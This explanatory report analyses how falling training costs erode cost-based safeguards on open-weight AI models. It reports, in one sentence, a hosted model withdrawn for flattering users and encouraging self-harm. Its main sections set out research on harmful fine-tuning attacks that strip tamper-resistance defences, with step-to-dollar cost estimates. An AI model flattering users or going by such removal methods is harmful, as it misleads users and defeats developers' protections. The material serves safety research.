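# How falling training costs erode cost-based safeguards against AI misuse

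## Why a safeguard that works by cost has an expiry date

A cost-based safeguard makes misusing an artificial intelligence (AI) model more expensive, by requiring more computing power or data, but not impossible. It mainly deters attackers who cannot pay. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and better training methods need less of it for the same result, so the number of people who can pay keeps growing. Such a safeguard therefore has a limited lifetime, which ends when the cheapest way to obtain the withheld capability costs less than the most a given attacker can or will spend.

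### Models, weights and training compute

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers start with random weights and let an algorithm adjust them over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, costs far less because most of what the model needs is already in the weights.

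Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from the same year, took about a thousand times as much, and GPT-4 was the first to pass 10^25 FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

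A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can still withdraw it after release. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

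### Blocking misuse and pricing it

Some safeguards block misuse. The provider of a hosted model can run a content filter that stops harmful requests and answers, and can close the accounts of malicious users. An attacker cannot get past such a filter by spending more on computing, because the attacker has no weights to retrain. Bengio and colleagues report that users sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. But those failures come from gaps in the filter, and their timing does not depend on the price of chips.

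On an open-weight model, the same filter is separate software that the user can leave switched off, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Data filtering is the clearest example: developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, judge that this practice slows or deters adversaries but does not block them, since anyone who has the weights, enough compute and the missing data can fine-tune the model on that data.

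Rosati and colleagues (2024) formalized the distinction in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold, which is the highest score they will accept. A model has strong resistance if its score stays at or below the threshold however many steps of harmful training an attacker runs. It has weak resistance if the score stays there only up to some number of steps, so the defender tries to make that number larger than the attacker can afford. Weak resistance is therefore a cost-based safeguard, with the cost measured in training steps.

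Current defences for open-weight models are relatively weak. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is consistent with this. It tested six defences on four models by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for longer. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs against defended models. On Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, the runs with the highest learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) brought every defended model within 0.013 of the undefended one on the harmfulness score. In most cases, the defences had delayed the attack. The attacker also chooses the training budget after release, when the developer can no longer change the model, so a defence that held at one budget in the developer's tests may not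 hold at a larger one.

Strong resistance may be possible in principle. Rosati and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that would prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorisation. However, their framework assumes that the attacker cannot afford to train a comparable model from scratch, and that this will remain true of most attackers. No safeguard on a single model can guarantee this, and an attacker who can afford to train their own has no need to modify the safeguarded one. How long the assumption holds depends on the price of training.

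### The access effect and the performance effect

The standard account of how a capability spreads as its requirements fall began with training data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) describe a model's performance as a function f of the quantity of training data d. More data always improves performance, but eventually by less and less. One simple way to represent a better method is to multiply the data by a factor a greater than 1. A dataset of size d then works as well as one of size a × d did before, so performance rises from f(d) to f(a × d).

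The performance that once needed d examples now needs only d/a, so a given capability costs less and more people can reach it. This is the access effect. Someone who still has all d examples can train a better model than before on the same budget, which is the performance effect. On a graph of performance against data, the access effect appears as a leftward shift of the curve and the performance effect as an upward shift.

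Tucker and colleagues use deepfakes, fabricated video of real people, to show why this matters for misuse. A method that needed thousands of hours of footage of the victim would threaten few people, but one system of the time needed as few as 32 video frames. They also caution that wider access does not automatically mean more harm, because defenders gain from the same efficiency. The net result depends on whether attack or defence improves faster in each field.

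Pilz and colleagues applied the two effects to compute. In their model, the price and speed of chips determine how many operations a dollar buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations produce. Both improve with time, and the improvements multiply. If chips give twice the operations per dollar and algorithms need half the operations, the same performance costs a quarter as much.

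Their examples show how quickly training costs can fall. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, or a factor of about 3.8 a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2 times a year. Newer figures show the access effect in the price of using models too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell roughly 5 to 10 times a year for leading models. However, they measured the cost of running a finished model, and a safeguard that depends on the cost of training may not weaken at the same rate.

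Pilz and colleagues use three actors to show who gains access to a "Capability X", and when. A model acquires this capability once its performance passes a fixed threshold. The actors are a large compute investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor that spends a moderate sum, such as a company that adds AI tools to its products, and an individual or small research group with very little to spend. Their budgets stay the same while efficiency improves. At t = 0, none of them can afford enough performance to cross the threshold. The large investor crosses it by t = 1, the secondary actor at t = 2, and the individual or small group at t = 3. By then the two richer actors are well past the threshold, because the performance effect also increases the performance they get for the same spending.

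For a safeguard, the individual at t = 3 matters most. A developer who relies on cost to keep a dangerous capability from people with small budgets excludes them only until they can afford it. Slower progress by the leading developers would not necessarily help. Where performance hits a ceiling, the leaders' advantage shrinks, but the access effect continues.

The example makes three simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax, and these skew the timetable in different directions. First, it holds budgets constant, but the largest budgets are growing. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. The leaders therefore reach a given capability sooner and pull further ahead, though a constant budget may still be a fair description of a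 lone attacker. Second, the example gives everyone the same algorithms at the same time. Leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret, which delays the actors behind them. Third, it assumes that each actor can use only the models it has trained itself, which makes the timetable too slow. When a large developer publishes a model's weights, individuals can use that model long before they could afford to train one like it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in cyber capabilities at only six to seven months.

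### The lifetime formula

The access effect turns into a date with very little mathematics. Let C₀ be the cost today of obtaining the withheld capability by the cheapest route, and suppose that this cost falls by the same factor g every year. After one year it is C₀/g, after two years C₀/g^2, and after t years C₀/g^t. The safeguard expires at the time T when the cost has come down to the attacker's budget B:

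C₀ / g^T = B

Rearranging gives g^T = C₀/B, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

**T = ln(C₀/B) / ln(g)**

The performance effect leads to the same date. Each year, a fixed budget B can achieve what would have taken g times as much money the year before, so it reaches the equivalent of C₀ after T years, when B × g^T = C₀.

Take a barrier of $1 million and an attacker with $10,000. The ratio C₀/B is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.61. At g = 1.49, the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured, ln(g) is 0.399 and the barrier lasts about 11.5 years. At g = 4.2, which the EA Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* obtains by multiplying a threefold yearly gain from software by 1.4 from hardware, ln(g) is 1.435 and the barrier lasts about 3.2 years. The same $1 million barrier gives very different protection against other budgets:

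| Attacker's budget | Lifetime at g = 1.49 | Lifetime at g = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17.3 years | 4.8 years |
| $10,000 | 11.5 years | 3.2 years |
| $100,000 | 5.8 years | 1.6 years |
| $1 million | none | none |

Each row differs from the next by the same number of years because the lifetime depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Making a safeguard ten times as expensive to defeat adds about 5.8 years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster one, whatever the starting point. An estimate of C₀ that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by less than six months at g = 4.2. Errors in g matter more, since moving from 1.49 to 4.2 divides every lifetime in the table by 3.6.

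Rearranging the formula as C₀ = B × g^T gives the amount a safeguard must initially cost to defeat if it is to hold for T years against an attacker with budget B. To keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard must cost about $33,000 to defeat at release if g is 1.49, and about $740,000 if g is 4.2. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses this version of the calculation and treats safeguards on open weights as a way to gain time for other defences.

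This simplest form of the formula assumes that the budget stays fixed and that there is a single cost, all of which falls at the same steady rate. It also takes its inputs as given. C₀ is the cost of the cheapest route, so a developer's estimate of the cost of one attack is too high if another route is cheaper. The following sections measure C₀, B and g.

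## Name the attacker, the capability and every way to reach it

To estimate C₀ and B, a forecaster must first say which capability the safeguard withholds, and from whom. "Stops terrorists from misusing biology" is too vague to support an estimate. A usable statement gives the task, the attacker's skills, and the time and money the attacker can spend. The policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models, comes close. It describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects such descriptions from the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Several policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and three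 describe no attacker.

### Recognising that the capability has come back

The most direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to the model and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They multiply two easier measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

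Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.7 and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, for a score of 0.035. If an attacker trains away the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.665, although accuracy hasn't changed. Data filtering aims to lower accuracy instead, but each question has four possible answers, so a model that always complies and only guesses still scores about 0.25. A forecaster should therefore compare a model's score with the score from guessing and with that of a similar model that never had the safeguard.

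The score usually rises gradually as harmful training continues, with no clear point at which the safeguard breaks. The forecaster therefore has to set a threshold in advance, such as 90% of the way from the protected model's score to the unprotected model's. The circumvention cost is the cost of reaching that threshold. Lower thresholds cost less to reach, so it helps to report the cost for several.

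Full recovery on a benchmark may still fall short of the capability that matters. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That summer Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether leading models helped beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people given both the internet and leading models with the safety filters switched off, four finished the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 given only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. A pooled analysis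 estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The benefit was much clearer for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

In the same 2026 study, average scores on a test of practical virology knowledge were 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. A forecast based on a benchmark therefore estimates when that knowledge will become available again, but a beginner may not be able to use it in a laboratory until later.

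### Setting the budgets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scale of attackers that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. An amateur spends up to $1,000 over several days, and a lone professional up to $10,000 over several weeks. Ten experienced professionals, such as a cybercrime syndicate or a well-resourced terrorist organisation, spend up to $1 million over several months. A state spends up to $10 million on a standard operation and up to $1 billion on one of its top priorities. These figures describe single operations to steal AI models or the methods behind them, so they are only a rough guide to other kinds of misuse.

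Estimates of attackers' budgets can be checked against the costs of past attacks, which Zhang gathered in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000, close to RAND's figure for a funded group. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Assuming that budget instead of $1 million shortens a safeguard's estimated lifetime by about three years at g = 4.2, and by more than ten at g = 1.49. Records of such expensive plots are rare, and Zhang treats the top of the budget scale as preliminary.

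| Attacker | Working budget | Range to test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone person | $10,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | RAND's amateur and lone professional; European plots in Zhang |
| Funded group | $1 million | $50,000 to $69 million | RAND's syndicate; larger attacks in Zhang |
| State | $10 million | Up to $1 billion | RAND's standard and top-priority operations |

A dollar budget is least informative about states. RAND points out that a state with existing infrastructure pays much less for an additional operation than it would if it started from nothing. The same reasoning applies to a state that already owns a large stock of AI chips. With a budget of $1 billion, it could also develop a leading system of its own, and no cost-based safeguard would stop it.

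Few attackers would wait years for prices to fall. In the American terrorism data that Zhang uses, 98% of planning cycles ended within three years. So an expiry date is better understood as the date when a new attacker with a given budget can first afford the capability.

### Listing the routes

An attacker who wants a capability that a developer has withheld from an open-weight model has at least four ways to get it:

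- **Undo the safeguard.** The attacker downloads the protected model and fine-tunes it until the capability returns. The price is the circumvention cost.
- **Train a model from scratch.** The attacker starts from random weights and pays the from-scratch cost.
- **Distil a stronger model.** The attacker collects the outputs of a model that has the capability and trains another model on them, paying for both steps.
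- **Download another model.** If an equally able open-weight model has no safeguard, the attacker pays only to run it.

A state might also steal the weights of an unreleased model, for which RAND lists 38 methods of attack.

The attacker can choose among these routes, so the cheapest sets the deterrent:

C₀ = min(C_undo, C_scratch, C_distil, C_download)

If undoing a safeguard costs $500,000 and getting the same capability through distillation costs $50,000, the safeguard deters only people with less than $50,000. Making it ten times as expensive to undo would deter no one else. Downloading another model that already has the capability can bring the attacker's cost close to zero. Zhang reports that in August 2025, when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release, other open-weight models performed about as well on practical biological knowledge.

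The cheapest route today may not be the first one an attacker can afford. Suppose undoing the safeguard costs $100,000 and training from scratch costs $1 million, and that the first cost falls by a factor of 1.49 a year and the second by a factor of 4.2. Training from scratch becomes cheaper after about 2.2 years. An attacker with $10,000 could afford it after 3.2 years, but could not afford to undo the safeguard until 5.8 years had passed. A forecaster therefore has to compute a date for every route and take the earliest as the end of the safeguard's lifetime.

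### Training from scratch as a ceiling

Tamper resistance, the difficulty of undoing a safeguard by changing the weights, only stops attackers who can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since those who can don't need the protected one. Even a perfect safeguard on a model that costs $10 million to train would therefore add at most $10 million to an attacker's computing bill. It would stop an attacker with $10,000 for at most 4.8 years at g = 4.2.

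The longest possible lifetime may be much shorter than this. Pretraining covers many subjects, most of them irrelevant to the attacker, whereas fine-tuning needs to cover only the missing one. For a model of a given size, computing cost is roughly proportional to the amount of data processed. If the relevant material were 1% of the original training data, one pass through it would cost about $100,000 instead of $10 million, and the longest possible lifetime against the same attacker would be 1.6 years.

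That 1% is only an illustration. A resistant model might need many passes through the data, which the attacker first has to find or make. Training from scratch also costs more than its computing bill, since it takes more than computing power. An attacker without the skill to manage a large training run might choose to undo a safeguard even if the computing for that cost more than the computing for training from scratch.

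### Skill, laboratories and the risk of being caught

Until recently, fine-tuning a model required someone who could set up a training run and fix it when it failed. Zhang puts changing a model's weights at the fourth of five levels of technical skill. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, are removing much of this barrier. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. Agents remain weaker at original research. In one test the review describes, an agent completed substantial engineering over six days, but experts rejected both papers it wrote. This weakness does little to protect a safeguard, because an attacker following a published method needs engineering more than new ideas.

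Agents also reduce the expertise needed for biological work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In a laboratory test, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, so a scientist who changes subject could benefit in ways that a complete beginner would not.

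It is less certain how far models reduce the skill needed for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues gave their 153 novices an equipped laboratory and materials, but only nine finished the core tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their case rests on professional experience, and the trial's low completion rate counts against it. Repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence than either that experience or the original result.

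Automated laboratories could take over some of the handwork, but people still have to build and supply them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments. People built and configured it, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. A user of such a laboratory needs less skill, but equipment and materials still cost money. OpenAI tested how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, but the test took place in simulation, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

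The risk of being caught differs by route. A hosted model's provider can watch for suspicious requests. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for worrying biological research, and it blocked the conversations (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Distilling a hosted model exposes the attacker to the same kind of monitoring. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers largely avoids it, a limit on oversight that NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also notes. An attacker who uses AI agents still risks being caught when buying controlled materials or using a shared laboratory, where colleagues may ask questions.

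### Whom a $10,000 computing bill deters

These other costs weaken the case for a computing barrier, because the attacker has to pay them too. Someone who can already afford to make and use a biological weapon is unlikely to give up over another $10,000 for computing. Let L be the cost of everything except the AI capability, and C₀ the cost of the capability. The safeguard excludes only people with funds between L and L + C₀, because anyone with less could not carry out the attack even if the capability were free, and anyone with more can pay for everything. If laboratory work and materials cost $200,000, a $10,000 barrier excludes only people who have between $200,000 and $210,000, and most of them could probably raise the difference.

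B is smaller than the total budgets in the table because it includes only what the attacker has left to spend on the AI capability after paying for everything else.

The argument is weaker where L is small. Zhang gives the example of a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training, free use of a university laboratory and less than $1,000. A $10,000 bill could stop this person, although someone with that training also needs less help from a model. Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so computing can make up much more of the total cost, and a barrier of the same size can exclude a larger share of would-be attackers.

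## Measure the compute needed to undo a safeguard

The developer of an open-weight model has more control over C_undo, the cost of undoing the safeguard, than over any other cost in C₀. Researchers usually report C_undo as a number of fine-tuning steps. In each step, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a small batch of examples. An attacker pays in dollars, so a forecaster needs a credible count of the steps that restore the capability and a way to convert that count into dollars.

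### Two ways to make harmful fine-tuning expensive

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a handful of fine-tuning steps can undo it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers of stronger defences want removal to take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps.

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, since a model that agrees to everything but no longer makes sense is of little use. *A Few Steps Further* sorts fifteen recent defences by which of these two properties they aim to deny the attacker. Twelve are anchoring defences, which aim to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. In Booster, for example, the developer simulates one harmful step during safety training and penalises the model for how much it learns from that step. The other three are self-destruction defences, which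 aim to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. In SDD, for example, the developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. An attacker who then trains the model towards harmful answers should also weaken its ability to follow instructions.

According to the paper, all fifteen defences share a weakness. The developer has to build each one around a limited picture of the attacker: a bounded change to the model, its internal patterns at release, a short simulated attack, or a trained link between harmful and ordinary behaviour. An attacker who keeps training may therefore move the weights beyond the region the defence covers.

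### TAR and its reported resistance

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is a representative anchoring defence and one of the first to claim substantial resistance in a language model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used it mainly to withhold knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters (its individual weights). The method has five steps:

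1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering.
2. The developer runs a simulated attack on the model, consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. The developer measures how well the attack worked and calculates a correction that would make it work less well. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of the original weights through all 64 steps. TAR uses a shortcut, which treats the correction for the attacked model as if it also suited the original.
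4. The developer calculates another correction to protect ordinary ability. It penalises worse predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's internal activity on that text.
5. The developer adds the two corrections, applies them to the original weights and returns to step 2. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

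λ_TR × L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

averaged over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, L_retain is low when the model has kept its ordinary ability, and the two λ values set how much each goal counts. The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. When the developers simply rewarded large errors by the attacked model, it resisted the first few steps and then recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty about the next word instead, the resistance lasted through the whole simulated attack.

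Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the biology version against 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. A model with an earlier safeguard, RMU, went from 31.2% to 64.9%. The researchers reported that TAR withstood "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average across the three weapons fields. A version meant to preserve refusals did less well. After five attacks, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the model without TAR.

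The reported resistance did not hold up well in later tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and another anchoring defence, RepNoise. They changed details such as the training software, the prompt format, the fine-tuning data and the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of a run such as the order of examples. None of these changes requires a larger budget, but they overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. The researchers caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

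### When the attacker keeps training

*A Few Steps Further* tested its longer attacks against four anchoring defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning and Booster) and two self-destruction defences (CTRAP and SDD), each on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used three learning rates for each pairing of defence and model, which made 72 runs against defended models. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 training steps. At 21 points in each run, a judge model scored answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and 600 ordinary questions tested general ability.

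Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so the defence delayed the rise very little. On Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of a model defended by Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its general ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

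One defence, VAA, held on one model. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. However, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on general ability before the attack, against 0.664 for the undefended version, so the developer would have given up more than a third of the model's score for this protection. VAA held less well elsewhere. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241.

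The attacker did not always end up with a useful model. In the same Qwen3 run, general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. The loss was smaller with CTRAP on Zephyr, where ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. This lost ability is a drawback for the attacker that a step count does not measure.

The experiment used one random seed and one set of harmful examples, and it left out nine of the fifteen defences, including TAR. A determined attacker could also run a much longer attack than any tested, and VAA, which protected Zephyr in the experiment, might fail against it.

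### When the attacker searches for the best settings

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering attack against 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of attack and model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

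Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had added defences to. The released TAR model reduced the worst result by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from ignoring the required answer format.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of that of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 0.10 but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher.

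Larger models were no safer. In a smaller search, an attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. The same attack brought the 8-billion-parameter models from those families to 0.81 and 0.83. These tests covered only safeguards that make a model refuse, and safeguards that keep a model from ever learning a subject may be harder to undo. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards also fail without retraining, at much lower cost.

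### From steps to dollars

Converting a step count into money takes four lines of arithmetic:

- tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length
- FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ operations a GPU performs in an hour
- cost = GPU-hours × rental price per hour

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The batch size is the number of examples in each step, and the sequence length is the number of tokens in each example. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

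GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, never reach their advertised speed in practice. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rents for $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its maximum speed. At that speed, it performs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour.

The attack in *A Few Steps Further* ran for 3,375 steps with a batch size of 8 and a sequence length of up to 512. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the calculation is:

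- 3,375 × 8 × 512 = 13.8 million tokens
- 6 × 8 billion × 13.8 million = 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP
- 6.6 × 10^17 ÷ 1.2 × 10^18 = 0.55 GPU-hours
- 0.55 × $4 = **$2.20**

This estimate could be too high or too low. Many examples are shorter than 512 tokens, and the runs used LoRA, which needs fewer than six operations per parameter because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. But small batches can leave much of a GPU idle. At 10% of the maximum speed instead of 34%, the run would cost about $7.50, which an amateur with $1,000 could still afford many times over.

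The attacker may also have to pay for failed attempts. If each of the 40 settings in a search like TamperBench's cost as much as this run, the search would cost about $90, and repeating it for all nine kinds of tampering would cost about $800. An attacker who copies a published recipe can avoid most of that expense. A forecaster can therefore use the cost of the single run as the low estimate of C_undo and the cost of the full search as the high estimate.

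A safeguard can withstand many training steps and still be cheap to undo. At the same batch size and sequence length, the 500 steps in TAR's standard test would cost about 33 cents on an 8-billion-parameter model. To cost an attacker $10,000, a safeguard on a model of that size would have to withstand about 15 million such steps. Batch sizes also vary widely between studies, so the cost of 1,000 steps can differ many times over, and the number of tokens is a better basis for comparing safeguards.

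### Mistakes that make a safeguard look stronger

The most common mistake is to stop the attack at a fixed budget. If a model is still safe after 500 steps, C_undo exceeds the cost of those steps, but by an unknown amount. A better test extends the attack until the capability returns or the cost exceeds the attacker budget, and reports results along the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) built *TAMPERTEST* to monitor a model this way throughout fine-tuning, whereas traditional evaluations test it only at the start and the end. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers measured several hundred for the best defences.

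Testing with one random seed can also mislead, because an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack costs $2 and succeeds with one seed in five. A single test would most likely show the safeguard holding, but an attacker who kept trying would pay $10 on average. In general, if one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of success is c/p. Averaging over different attacks also understates the risk, because an attacker would choose the one that worked best. TAR's 35.2%, for example, was a mean over 26 attacks.

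A weak simulated attacker can make an ineffective defence look successful. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. Against this attack, Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences. The way a model's weights are written down can also matter. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that equivalent forms of the same model can recover at different speeds.

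Finally, a test has to measure the model's general ability both before and after the attack. Without the first measurement, a defence can appear to work only because it has crippled the model, and a developer would be unlikely to release a crippled model. Without the second, the test counts models that the attack has broken as successful attacks, so the safeguard looks weaker than it is. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

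### How resistance grows with model size

Nearly all these tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest models have trillions. A forecaster has to extrapolate, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* proposes a power law for the purpose:

**C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k**

Here C₀ is the measured cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the predicted cost for a model with N parameters. The exponent k sets how fast the cost grows with model size. If undoing a safeguard costs $100 at 7 billion parameters, then at 700 billion it costs $1,000 with k = 0.5, $10,000 with k = 1 and $1 million with k = 2. An attacker with $10,000 can afford to undo the safeguard immediately if k is 0.5 or 1, and after 3.2 years if k is 2 and g = 4.2.

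In the conversion from steps to dollars, the cost per token is proportional to N, so k depends on how the number of tokens the attacker needs changes with model size. If that number is the same at every size, k is 1. If it rises with size, k is greater than 1, and if it falls, k is less than 1.

The post gives two reasons to expect a low k. Larger models learn more from each example, and they may be able to work out missing knowledge from related subjects. A low k would weaken cost-based safeguards. By the post's calculation, if g is 4.2, even a safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo at 7 billion parameters would need a k of almost 2 to hold for three years at 70 billion parameters against an attacker with $10,000. Its author knew of no published measurement of k for any safeguard.

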